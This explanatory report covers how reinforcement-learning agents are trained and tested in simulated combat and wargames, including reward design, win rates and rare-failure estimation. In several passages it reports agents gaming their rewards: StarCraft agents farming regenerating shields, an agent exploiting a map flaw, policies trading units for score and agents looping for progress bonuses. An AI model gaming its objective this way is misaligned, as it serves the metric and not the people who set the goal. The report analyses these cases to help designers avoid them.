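# Explaining and testing reinforcement-learning policies in simulated combat and wargames

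## How a combat policy is learned in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high numerical score. Military researchers use it to train software that flies simulated fighter aircraft, moves small units over digital terrain or commands a force in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which opposing sides make decisions. They call the program an agent and its rule for choosing actions a policy. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets these parameters, and nobody writes the tactics down. An engineer who inspects the trained network sees only parameter values, which don't explain its decisions. An armed force that wants to use such a policy therefore needs other ways to explain those decisions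 and to test the policy in situations that rarely arose in training.

Older planning aids relied on rules and constraints that specialists wrote by hand. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021), a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, traces such projects back to the 1990s and finds that they all needed long and costly manual revision for every new weapon or tactic. Learning from simulated battles could remove most of that labour, but people still have to write the simulator and the reward, and they can get either wrong.

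*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point that should eventually help junior infantry leaders plan an attack. The leader draws up the mission in the Tactical Assault Kit, a mapping and planning program widely used across the US forces. AGAMOTTO passes the positions to RIDE, a military simulator that works with the Unity game engine. In one mode, the simulator plays back the leader's own plan. In the other, a reinforcement-learning agent searches for a course of action, a plan the squad could use to carry out its mission.

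The early experiments simulate an "attack to destroy", a mission in which the leader must make an enemy force ineffective, typically by reducing its numbers. Two squads of about ten soldiers each, armed only with small arms, face each other in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the National Training Center in California. Corbett sets a six-hour limit for producing an answer, roughly the time a squad or platoon has to plan, and runs everything on one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

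### States, rewards and returns

At each time step $t$, the simulation is in a state $s_t$, which here consists of the positions of the friendly and enemy soldiers. The agent chooses an action $a_t$, such as moving a fraction of a metre or firing a shot. Its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The simulator then computes the next state and gives a reward $r_t$, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. An episode is one engagement from start to finish. In AGAMOTTO, it ends when either squad is destroyed or after 5,000 steps.

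Training tries to maximise the return, the discounted sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a late reward count for less than an early one, which determines how far ahead a plan can usefully reach. Corbett uses 0.99, so a reward 100 decisions ahead keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, and one 500 decisions ahead keeps less than 1 per cent.

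The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected (average) return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$. The function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy from then on. The advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Because a return is a sum, an analyst can also split it into named parts such as kills and losses, which is called reward decomposition.

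### Training algorithms

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats value-based and policy-based methods as separate families, and combat research draws on both.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the current policy plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of each action taken. It then updates the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. To prevent one unrepresentative batch from changing the policy too much, PPO calculates the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and ignores any gain from moving that ratio outside a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. After the update, it discards the batch and collects another.

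Value-based methods learn $Q$ and derive the policy from it. The deep Q-network (DQN) stores past experience and replays it during training. For each replayed step, it moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. This works well when the agent chooses from a short list of distinct orders, but badly for continuous controls such as a throttle, because the agent cannot compare every possible setting.

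Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm in AGAMOTTO, combines the two ideas. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines actor-critic methods as those that simultaneously estimate an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness at every step, so the agent maximises the sum of $r_t + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$. The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its choices widely, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The bonus keeps the agent exploring, and replaying stored experience makes better use of each simulated step. Corbett chose SAC for these properties and for its general stability.

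All of these algorithms need a lot of simulated fighting. Goecks and colleagues adapted the strategy game StarCraft II to represent a brigade attack across a dry riverbed, and their agents needed more than 40 million training steps to reach satisfactory results. The group could simulate 8 million steps a day with 35 processors, so training would take at least five days. In OpSim, a military simulator, the same group ran 212,000 battles in 44 hours on a high-performance computing facility. A squad leader with six hours and one desktop computer has far less time and computing power.

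### Opponents, hierarchies and limited views

A policy trained against a single scripted enemy may learn little beyond that enemy's habits. Self-play replaces the script with copies or earlier versions of the agent, so the opposition improves as the agent does. The classic example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver, who developed AlphaGo Zero, recalls that the program rediscovered through self-play the corner patterns that human players had refined over centuries, and later dropped some of them in favour of its own.

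Opposing sides in combat often have different forces, unlike players in Go, who have the same pieces. The manual for Unity's learning toolkit, Unity's *Agents*, separates symmetric games, in which all agents share one policy, from asymmetric games, in which each side learns its own. Researchers can also train one policy against another that has stopped learning. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a fleeing policy against the most advanced version of a fighting policy. The fleeing side escaped without loss in over half of the encounters with up to three aircraft a side, and less often in larger ones. Such results depend on the policy doing the chasing. In AGAMOTTO, Corbett describes learning on the friendly side only.

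Larger scenarios are also harder to learn, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of units. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) cites a series of studies in which reinforcement learning worked in small combat scenarios but often performed poorly when researchers scaled it up. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) propose dividing the problem among a hierarchy of three levels: a commander sets subgoals for a manager, the manager sets subgoals for an operator, and only the operator moves a unit on the board. Each level works from its own simplified view of the battle, and researchers can train the levels towards different goals. Black and Darken acknowledge that the best solution within the hierarchy may not be the best solution to the original problem. In AGAMOTTO, the simulator also handles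 a small part of the task by holding the soldiers in a fixed formation while they move. This keeps the task manageable but rules out bounding, in which one part of a unit moves while another covers it.

The agent seldom observes the full state. In OpSim, each unit receives 17 numbers, which depend partly on what its sensors detect. When the past matters, designers give the policy a memory by feeding it several recent observations at once or by using a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step.

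AGAMOTTO's policy receives the coordinates of its own location and of the objective's expected location. If these are its only inputs, it cannot tell a full squad from a lone survivor in the same place. It can learn by repetition that certain coordinates in Razish are bad places to be, but it receives no information about walls or streets that it could use in another village. A leader would expect both squad strength and terrain to change the plan.

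### What AGAMOTTO's reward pays for

Corbett regards the mission-driven reward as a core contribution of the work. It assigns the following values.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (success, episode ends) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (failure, episode ends) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
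| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps reached (episode ends) | 0 |

The following scores are our own calculations from this table, not Corbett's findings. We assume ten soldiers a side and, for now, leave out discounting and movement. Killing all ten enemies without loss earns 10 × 0.45 + 5 = 9.5. Killing all ten while losing nine of one's own earns 9.5 − 9 × 0.50 = 5, which is still far better than never engaging, which earns nothing. A squad that dies to the last soldier without killing anyone scores −10. If an attack could end only in a victory without loss or in this defeat, its expected score would be positive once the chance of victory passed about 51 per cent. Some missions may justify those odds, but the same scoring applies to every mission.

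The squad could also earn reward from the movement terms without fighting. If every step counts as a decision and the squad alternates between one step towards the enemy and one step away until time runs out, it earns 2,500 × 0.002 − 2,500 × 0.0008 = 3. This total depends on how often decisions are made. Unity's *Class DecisionRequester* lets a designer space them up to 20 steps apart, and at one decision every five steps the same back-and-forth movement would earn only 0.6.

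With a discount factor of 0.99, endless pacing is worth about 0.06 at the start of the episode. A perfect victory 500 decisions later is worth about the same, but steady progress towards it adds almost 0.2. Pacing would therefore outscore fighting mainly when the squad has little ground left to gain and seems likely to lose the fight. Corbett's text also mentions a small penalty at every step to encourage speed, but the table doesn't include it. A penalty above 0.0006 per decision would make the net reward for pacing negative.

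Corbett's early training attempts ran for more than eight hours and usually hit the step limit before the policy settled. The baseline run, with the simulator at 50 times normal speed, finished in 3.8 hours. Its rewards converged, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Corbett then ran four variants, each with one change.

| Run | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
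|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring unfamiliar states | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter planning horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Every run met the six-hour limit, and none achieved the mission. No one on either side died in the three highest-scoring runs. The only run in which any enemy died gave no rewards for individual kills, and it had one of the lowest scores. Corbett's explanation is that training very likely converged early on locally good paths and missed better ones that a human planner might find.

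Corbett does not describe how the squad moved in these runs, but the reward table narrows the possibilities. When nobody dies, the score comes only from the distance and collision terms. An average of 7.75 then requires at least 3,875 decisions that bring the squad closer, and moving strictly back and forth can earn at most 3. It is therefore more likely that the squad spent most of the episode closing in without fighting than that it moved back and forth. This inference fails if the published table omits a term, as the missing step penalty suggests it may. Corbett also reports only one result per variant, with no measure of spread, so the difference between 7.75 and 8.66 may be due to chance.

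### Why a reward for progress can go wrong

Designers add rewards for movement because victories alone are too rare to learn from. A squad that starts by moving at random in a large area may never win by chance, so it would never learn what leads to a win. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), a widely used benchmark for small-unit combat, offers either a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, or a "shaped" reward, the default, for damage dealt and units killed, with a bonus for victory.

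That default produced a well-known failure. Some enemy units in StarCraft II have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents passed up chances to kill such units, let the shields recover and then shot at them again, because each round of damage earned reward. In this case of reward misspecification, the agents maximised the reward as written, which was a poor substitute for winning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending.

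Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe in this respect. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, for instance the negative of the distance to the objective, and pays

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Apart from the discount, a step back then costs what the step forward earned. Added up with discounting over an episode of $T$ steps, the payments cancel except for the two ends, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the route taken in between makes no difference. Single steps in a loop may still carry a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, but no policy can raise its total return by looping. AGAMOTTO's distance terms do not have this form. A step back costs only 40 per cent of what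 a step forward pays.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a more extreme version in which the agent gets a bonus for approaching the goal and no penalty for retreating. Their PPO agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava. None of 20 runs learned the task with this bonus, while 19 of 20 learned it with no bonus and the same field of view. The agents trained with the bonus moved in loops in almost every episode.

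The safe form preserves the best policy, but training may still fail to find it. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agent's view and used a correctly formed reward based on the shortest path, 3 of 10 runs on the easier task never learned, compared with none without the added reward. They could not establish the cause. Using straight-line distance also more than doubled the rate of early deaths in the lava. These tests used toy grids without an enemy, and the numbers do not carry over to a village firefight, but the mechanism applies wherever a designer rewards progress. Results also varied between runs with identical settings, which is a reason not to read much into any single AGAMOTTO result.

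### Three questions that a high score leaves open

In AGAMOTTO, the agent learned to earn only part of the available reward, and its rewards converged at a level that excluded the 5-point bonus for victory. Corbett concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably insufficient for this use and proposes starting from the leader's own plan. One candidate method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, would imitate the steps in that plan that the critic rates highly and then try to improve on them with the mission reward. Corbett has not yet tested this method.

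Better training cannot settle whether a high return corresponds to what the commander wants, since a more capable algorithm would only find the nine-casualty victory sooner. Goecks and colleagues report that their policies sacrificed units for a higher final reward. They added a penalty for losses but found it hard to balance against the other goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends recording the real measures of the task separately from the training reward. Without Corbett's columns for kills and losses, for example, 8.66 would look like the best result of the five.

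Soldiers in AGAMOTTO's current simulation cannot take cover inside buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, so a plan that works there may fail on the ground. This problem is known as the simulation-to-reality gap. Faults in the simulator can also shape what the agent learns. In early experiments by Goecks and colleagues, an agent learned to exploit a flaw that let armoured vehicles cross terrain that should have been impassable. The error lay in the map, so correcting the reward would not have helped. The researchers write that such exploits often go unnoticed during training and are found only when someone closely examines the finished policy's behaviour.

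## What win rates in simulators and tournaments show

Researchers usually test a finished combat policy by stopping its training, running a set number of simulated engagements and counting its victories. This win rate does not depend on the training reward, so an agent cannot raise it by collecting bonuses for movement. It does depend on the opponent, the starting positions and the simulator's rules for declaring a winner, so two policies that each win 90 per cent of their fights may have faced very different tests.

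### Dogfights

In 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI could fly an F-16 in simulated close-range combat. Entries ranged from hand-written rules to fully learned policies, and eight teams became finalists. They practised against one another, against agents that DARPA supplied and against expert fighter pilots. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, in which a high-level policy switched between three separately trained low-level ones. The entry beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none and came second in the final tournament.

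An agent did damage continuously while it kept its opponent between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone ahead of its own nose. At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was $(3000-d)/2500$, which falls from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it sank below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw. An agent could therefore win because its opponent flew too low, and the 5–0 score does not show how the fights ended.

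The simulator also gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and health, without sensor noise, and accepted new control inputs 50 times a second. A pilot in a real dogfight has to judge most of this by eye. The result is good evidence that a learned policy can master the geometry of a gunfight in a simulator, but it provides little evidence about finding an enemy or coping with faulty sensors. DARPA's wider programme later moved on to flights with full-scale aircraft.

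*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) moves from single aircraft to teams of F-16s and slower A-4 Skyhawks, armed only with cannon. Each type of aircraft has three low-level policies, one for attacking, one for manoeuvring into position behind the enemy and one for evading. A commander policy chooses which one each aircraft uses. The researchers trained the commander only in three-against-three fights and tested it over 1,000 episodes at each of three team sizes. It won 90 per cent of the fights with three aircraft a side, 87 per cent with five and 83 per cent with ten. The modest decline suggests that its coordination carries over to formations larger than those it trained in.

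The opponents had the same low-level skills but chose among them at random, with fixed odds of 70 per cent for attack, 20 per cent for positioning and 10 per cent for evasion, so they were weaker than they may sound. The test therefore mainly measures how much a team gains by choosing skills to suit the situation. A policy without the hierarchy won none of its fights and lost at least 94 per cent. That policy also lacked the staged training, in which opponents became gradually harder, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the hierarchy from that of the training.

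Both studies use JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, but they score gunfire differently. In Selmonaj and colleagues' version, the cannon reaches 3.5 kilometres, nearly four times as far as in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and covers an eight-degree zone. An aircraft inside that zone has an 80 per cent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step. A policy that wins under one set of rules may need quite different tactics to win under the other.

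### Campaigns and wargames

The British consultancy Frazer-Nash developed Red Force Response, a tool that plays the enemy, for a project of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The planner commands the Blue side, and a PPO agent learns how the Red side could defeat it. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, by Chance, Pender and colleagues, reported two tests to NATO.

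In the first test, Blue armour advances on two bridges under the protection of air defences, and Red has to destroy the armour from the air before it captures the bridges. After 17,587 training episodes, the agent won 91 per cent of 200 evaluation campaigns, compared with 27 per cent for a plan written by a person. The second test used Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulator that several armed forces use. Blue attacks a small coastal area with two groups of tanks and a frigate, always by the same plan, and takes it within an hour if Red does nothing. The agent defended the area in 85 per cent of 500 runs. Its training reward combined the military objectives with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and the agent did clearly better than agents trained on either part alone.

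Chance and colleagues also mapped where the Red aircraft flew in the first scenario. The fighters gathered in the south-west, where they had learned to intercept a Blue strike aircraft on its way to attack a satellite ground station. Red needed that station to keep getting information about the whole battlefield. The tactic is sensible, but it works only if Blue's aircraft take that route.

For this tool, such dependence on one opponent is partly intended. A Blue commander wants to know whether anything can defeat the proposed plan, and an agent that specialises against that plan is well suited to finding out. The 91 per cent win rate shows that the plan has a serious weakness in the simulator, but not that the agent is a good commander or that a real enemy would win nine times out of ten. The simulator in the first test leaves out fuel, fatigue and morale, and the researchers note that a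 real Red commander might not accept the risks the agent took. If Blue changed its plan, the agent would need a new test and probably new training. Training and evaluation took about 16 hours for the first scenario and 35 for the second.

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School use Atlatl, a deliberately simple wargame played on a hexagonal grid and scored on kills, losses and control of urban areas. In *Using Convolution Neural Networks to Develop Robust Combat Behaviors Through Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon and Goericke (2021) trained agents in eight scenarios, starting with two units against one, and reported optimal or near-optimal play in each. Researchers can work out the best possible score in scenarios this small and measure how far an agent falls short of it, which a win rate does not show.

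Larger scenarios gave mixed results. Black and Darken built an agent that chooses among several complete behaviours, some scripted and some learned. Before each move, a separate network for each behaviour predicts the final score that behaviour would reach, and the agent uses the behaviour with the highest prediction. The agent scored 62.6 per cent higher than the best single behaviour. Each prediction assumes that the enemy follows one particular behaviour, so the gain may shrink against an enemy that acts differently.

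*Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) reports that initial tests of the school's full hierarchy of commander, manager and operator did not show improved performance. A hybrid, in which a learned policy made the high-level decisions and scripts carried them out, did improve performance. The success of learned hierarchies in dogfights has therefore not transferred easily to wargames.

### Agents against human players

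In a paper for a 2023 conference, Black and Darken stated that nobody had yet shown an AI agent to generally outperform people at wargaming, despite superhuman play in some other games. It is not established whether any agent has done so since. The AlphaDogfight result does not contradict their statement, because a duel between two aircraft does not require planning across many units, as a wargame does. Red Force Response comes closer to a counterexample, since it used Command: Modern Operations, a professional tool. But its agent faced a fixed plan there, and in the other simulator it beat only one human-written plan in one scenario. The 2025 air-combat tests had no human opponents, although Selmonaj and colleagues plan to collect feedback from pilots and use it in later training.

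A convincing test would need experienced players who can adapt during the game, several scenarios that the agent did not train on, and enough games to tell skill from luck.

### How precisely a test measures the win rate

Suppose a policy wins 91 of 100 independent fights. The Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true win rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

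Here $\hat p$ is the observed share of wins, $n$ is the number of fights and $z$ is 1.96. With $\hat p = 0.91$ and $n = 100$, the centre of the interval is 0.895 and its half-width is 0.057, so the interval runs from about 84 to 95 per cent. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true win rate. A rival that won 86 of its 100 fights could be just as good. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many fights.

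The intervals below are our own calculations with the same formula.

| Study | Opponent | Scenario | Runs | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope and colleagues | One expert pilot | Dogfight, one against one | 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| Chance and colleagues | Blue force that does not learn | Air attack on armour | 200 | 91% | 86–94% |
| Chance and colleagues | Fixed Blue plan | Coastal defence | 500 | 85% | 82–88% |
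| Selmonaj and colleagues | Random mix of learned skills | Dogfight, three a side | 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | Random mix of learned skills | Dogfight, five a side | 1,000 | 87% | 85–89% |
| Selmonaj and colleagues | Random mix of learned skills | Dogfight, ten a side | 1,000 | 83% | 81–85% |

Five straight wins are compatible with a true win rate of only 57 per cent against that pilot. The larger tests are barely precise enough to compare similar policies. Selmonaj and colleagues also trained their commander with a version of PPO, and that commander won 88, 82 and 80 per cent at the three team sizes. Their own algorithm did better at every size, but chance in the evaluation could readily explain every gap except the five-point one at five a side.

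These intervals cover chance variation in repeated fights against the same opponent under the same conditions. In the air test of Red Force Response, for example, the units start in fixed positions, and the campaigns differ because detections and hits are partly random. Another 20,000 campaigns would narrow the interval but would not show how the results would change if the Blue force took a different route.

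### What an average leaves out

A high overall win rate can hide a serious weakness. A policy that always wins from nine of ten equally common starting positions, but wins only 10 per cent of the time from the tenth, has an overall win rate of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91 per cent. An enemy who discovers the tenth position will choose it whenever possible, and the policy will lose nine out of ten of those fights.

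Win rates also depend on how a win is defined and how long a fight can last. Selmonaj and colleagues count a win whenever all opponents are destroyed, so a victory in which one aircraft out of ten survives counts as much as one without losses. They also gave each evaluation fight ten times as long as a training fight, because most of the larger battles would otherwise have ended as draws and the same policies would have had much lower win rates.

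Opponents differ between studies even more than rules do. *ACE*, Greco's 2026 master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, surveys the literature on learned air combat and finds that performance often depends strongly on the choice of opponent. One agent in the survey succeeded in 85.7 per cent of its fights against a program based on game theory, and another won 85.75 per cent against a decision tree, a set of branching if-then rules. These nearly identical figures do not show that the agents are equally good. An agent that trained against a script may have learned little more than how to exploit that script.

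Training results also vary with the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The seed affects the network's initial parameters and the actions the agent tries while learning. Runs that differ only in their seed can succeed or fail, as happened in the grid-world experiments with progress bonuses.

In an invented example, five training runs of the same algorithm produce policies that win 91, 88, 90, 60 and 86 per cent of their fights. If a researcher tests only the first policy, over 1,000 fights, the 95 per cent interval for that network's win rate is 89 to 93 per cent. The mean of all five is 83 per cent, with a standard deviation of 13 points, and the 95 per cent interval for the algorithm's average result runs from about 67 to 99 per cent. An armed force that wants to field the first network can rely on the narrow interval within the tested conditions, but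 it needs the wide one if it intends to retrain for each new aircraft or region.

### Policies that beat each other in a cycle

Combat policies may not fit a ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. For example, an aggressive policy might defeat one that manoeuvres patiently for position, the patient policy might defeat an evasive one, and the evasive policy might defeat the aggressive one by outlasting it.

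Suppose A beats B in 90 per cent of fights, B beats C in 90 per cent and C beats A in 90 per cent, as in rock-paper-scissors.

| Win rate of | against A | against B | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | – | 90% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 10% | – | 50% |

A, B and C have the same average win rate, so a single rating would predict an even fight between any two of them, but every pairing is lopsided. The average also depends on who else enters, even when the policies stay the same. If a second team submits a copy of B, A meets two opponents it usually beats and its average rises to 63 per cent, while C's falls to 37. If the team submits a copy of C instead, B comes first.

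Cycles can also make training look more successful than it is. If an agent trains only against its own latest version, it might start from A and discover C, then B and then A again. Each new version would defeat the previous one in 90 per cent of fights, but after three rounds the agent would be back where it started. Selmonaj and colleagues report that the final version of their F-16 attack policy won 64 per cent of duels against the version from the previous training stage and lost 15 per cent. This shows that the last stage gave the policy an advantage over its predecessor, but showing general progress would require tests against still earlier versions and outside opponents.

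Greco lists cycling among the known risks of self-play in dogfighting and proposes training against a pool of past policies instead of only the latest. The simplest safeguard in evaluation is to have every policy fight every other and publish the full table of win rates. The eight AlphaDogfight finalists would require 28 pairings. A policy's lowest win rate in the table is as informative as its average, because an enemy can choose how to fight.

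### What better scoring requires

A sound benchmark would test policies in scenarios kept out of training and against several kinds of opponent. It would repeat the training with several seeds, give confidence intervals and report the worst results alongside the mean. Greco's Autonomous Combat Environment (ACE) is meant to make air-combat research easier to compare. It combines simple training tasks with dogfights in JSBSim, and provides documented code, fixed evaluation procedures and recordings of each flight. Other researchers can rerun an experiment and inspect how an agent flew, which many earlier studies do not allow.

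One of the simple tasks, in which an agent has to fly to a point in space with no enemy present, shows why varied scenarios matter. When the point stayed in the same place, PPO, SAC and a third algorithm, TD3, all succeeded in ten out of ten runs. When it moved to a new place each episode, SAC succeeded ten times, PPO eight times and TD3 once. Ten runs are enough to show that TD3 did worse, but too few to tell whether SAC is better than PPO. In the fixed version, PPO's ten runs also had exactly the same reward and length. A policy that makes no random choices and always starts from the same position repeats the same flight, so those ten runs give no more information than one.

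The dogfights begin from four configurations, including favourable and unfavourable ones, so agents cannot rely on a single opening. However, agents also train from these configurations, so none is a held-out test. The only opponent is the agent's self-play partner. Greco fixed a single seed wherever possible, arguing that this isolates differences between algorithms from random variation. A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but one seed is not enough to determine whether the same algorithm would come out ahead with another.

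The reported results are averages over ten fights, with standard deviations. The standard deviations measure variation between fights and are not confidence intervals for the mean. After a short training run with a non-zero-sum reward, the first agent landed an average of 6.7 hits per fight, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Since the number of hits cannot be negative, a spread this wide means its performance was very uneven. The summary tables do not give the worst fight or a win rate.

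Longer training raised the average to 15.0 hits, with a standard deviation of 4.0. A variant of the agent that no longer received its opponent's full state landed 8.3. Greco concludes that information about the opponent makes an agent more effective and more consistent. This is plausible, but each agent fought its own training partner, and the partners differed, so the agent with 15.0 hits may have been better or may have had an easier target. Matches between the two agents, or against a common set of opponents, would help separate these explanations. Greco recommends adding several seeds and a broader range of opponents, including scripted pilots, older versions of the agent and opponents trained specifically to find its weaknesses.

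## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A policy that wins 90 per cent of its simulated fights may still, once in many thousands of engagements, fly an aircraft into the ground or fire on its own side. Such failures hardly change the win rate, but they may determine whether an armed force can use the policy at all. Testers have to define the failure precisely, for instance as any contact with terrain, before they can investigate whether it can happen and how often.

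A policy learns little about situations it seldom meets in training, and an ordinary test seldom includes them either. Red Force Response trained its policy for 17,587 episodes in its first scenario, so a situation that arises once in 10,000 episodes would have come up about twice. A test of 1,000 fights has less than a one-in-ten chance of including that situation even once. Over 10,000 missions, the policy would have a 63 per cent chance of meeting it at least once.

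### How many runs a low failure rate requires

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95 per cent confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

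The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, $n$ runs would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. A claim that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 runs therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same claim needs about 47,000 runs in total.

The runs must also differ from one another, since 30,000 copies of one flight count as a single run. A policy that fails on average once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, would probably still fail the test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

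Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than putting a ceiling on it. Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, divides the number of failures by the number of runs. Each run counts as 1 or 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the average over $n$ runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

When $p$ is small, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million runs when $p = 0.0001$. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that estimating a probability near $10^{-r}$ requires about $10^{r+2}$ samples.

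| Failure rate | Clean runs needed to claim a lower rate | Runs needed to measure it to within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |

Goecks and colleagues reached a speed of about 4,800 battles an hour in OpSim. At that speed, 30,000 battles would take about six hours, a million about nine days, and a hundred billion about 2,400 years.

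### Simulating the dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a run, such as faults, weather and starting positions. The simulator normally produces $x$ with probability $f(x)$, and the tester replaces this with another distribution, $g(x)$, called the proposal. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $g(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

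$$p = \sum_x I(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)$$

The last expression is an average over runs from the proposal, in which each failure counts with the weight $w(x) = f(x)/g(x)$. The tester can therefore run $n$ simulations from $g$ and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i)$$

This estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal gives some chance to every failure that can occur under $f$.

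In an invented example, an aircraft's sensor drops out in 1 run in 1,000, and the policy loses 1 in 10 of those runs. It never loses otherwise, so the true loss rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester makes the sensor drop out in half of the runs. Dropouts are now 500 times as common as normal, so each run with a dropout gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. Losses make up 5 per cent of the simulated runs, and the relative error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.95/(0.05\,n)}$, which falls to 10 per cent at 1,900 runs. A typical test of 1,900 runs contains 950 dropouts and 95 losses, which gives an estimated loss rate of 95 × 0.002 / 1,900 = 0.0001. Plain sampling would need about 500 times as many runs for the same precision.

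Suppose the policy has a second weakness that the tester doesn't know about. It loses 3 runs in 10,000 to an attack from below, whether or not the sensor works, so its true loss rate is about 4 in 10,000. About 950 of the test's 1,900 runs have no dropout, and there is a 75 per cent chance that none of these contains such a loss. The tester would then report a rate of 1 in 10,000 with an apparent error of 10 per cent, when the true rate is four times as high. If one of these runs does contain such a loss, that loss has a weight of 1.998, because runs without a dropout are about half as common in the test as they would normally be. It raises the estimate to more than 11 in 10,000, nearly three times the true rate. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but a single test of this length is unlikely to give an estimate close to the true rate.

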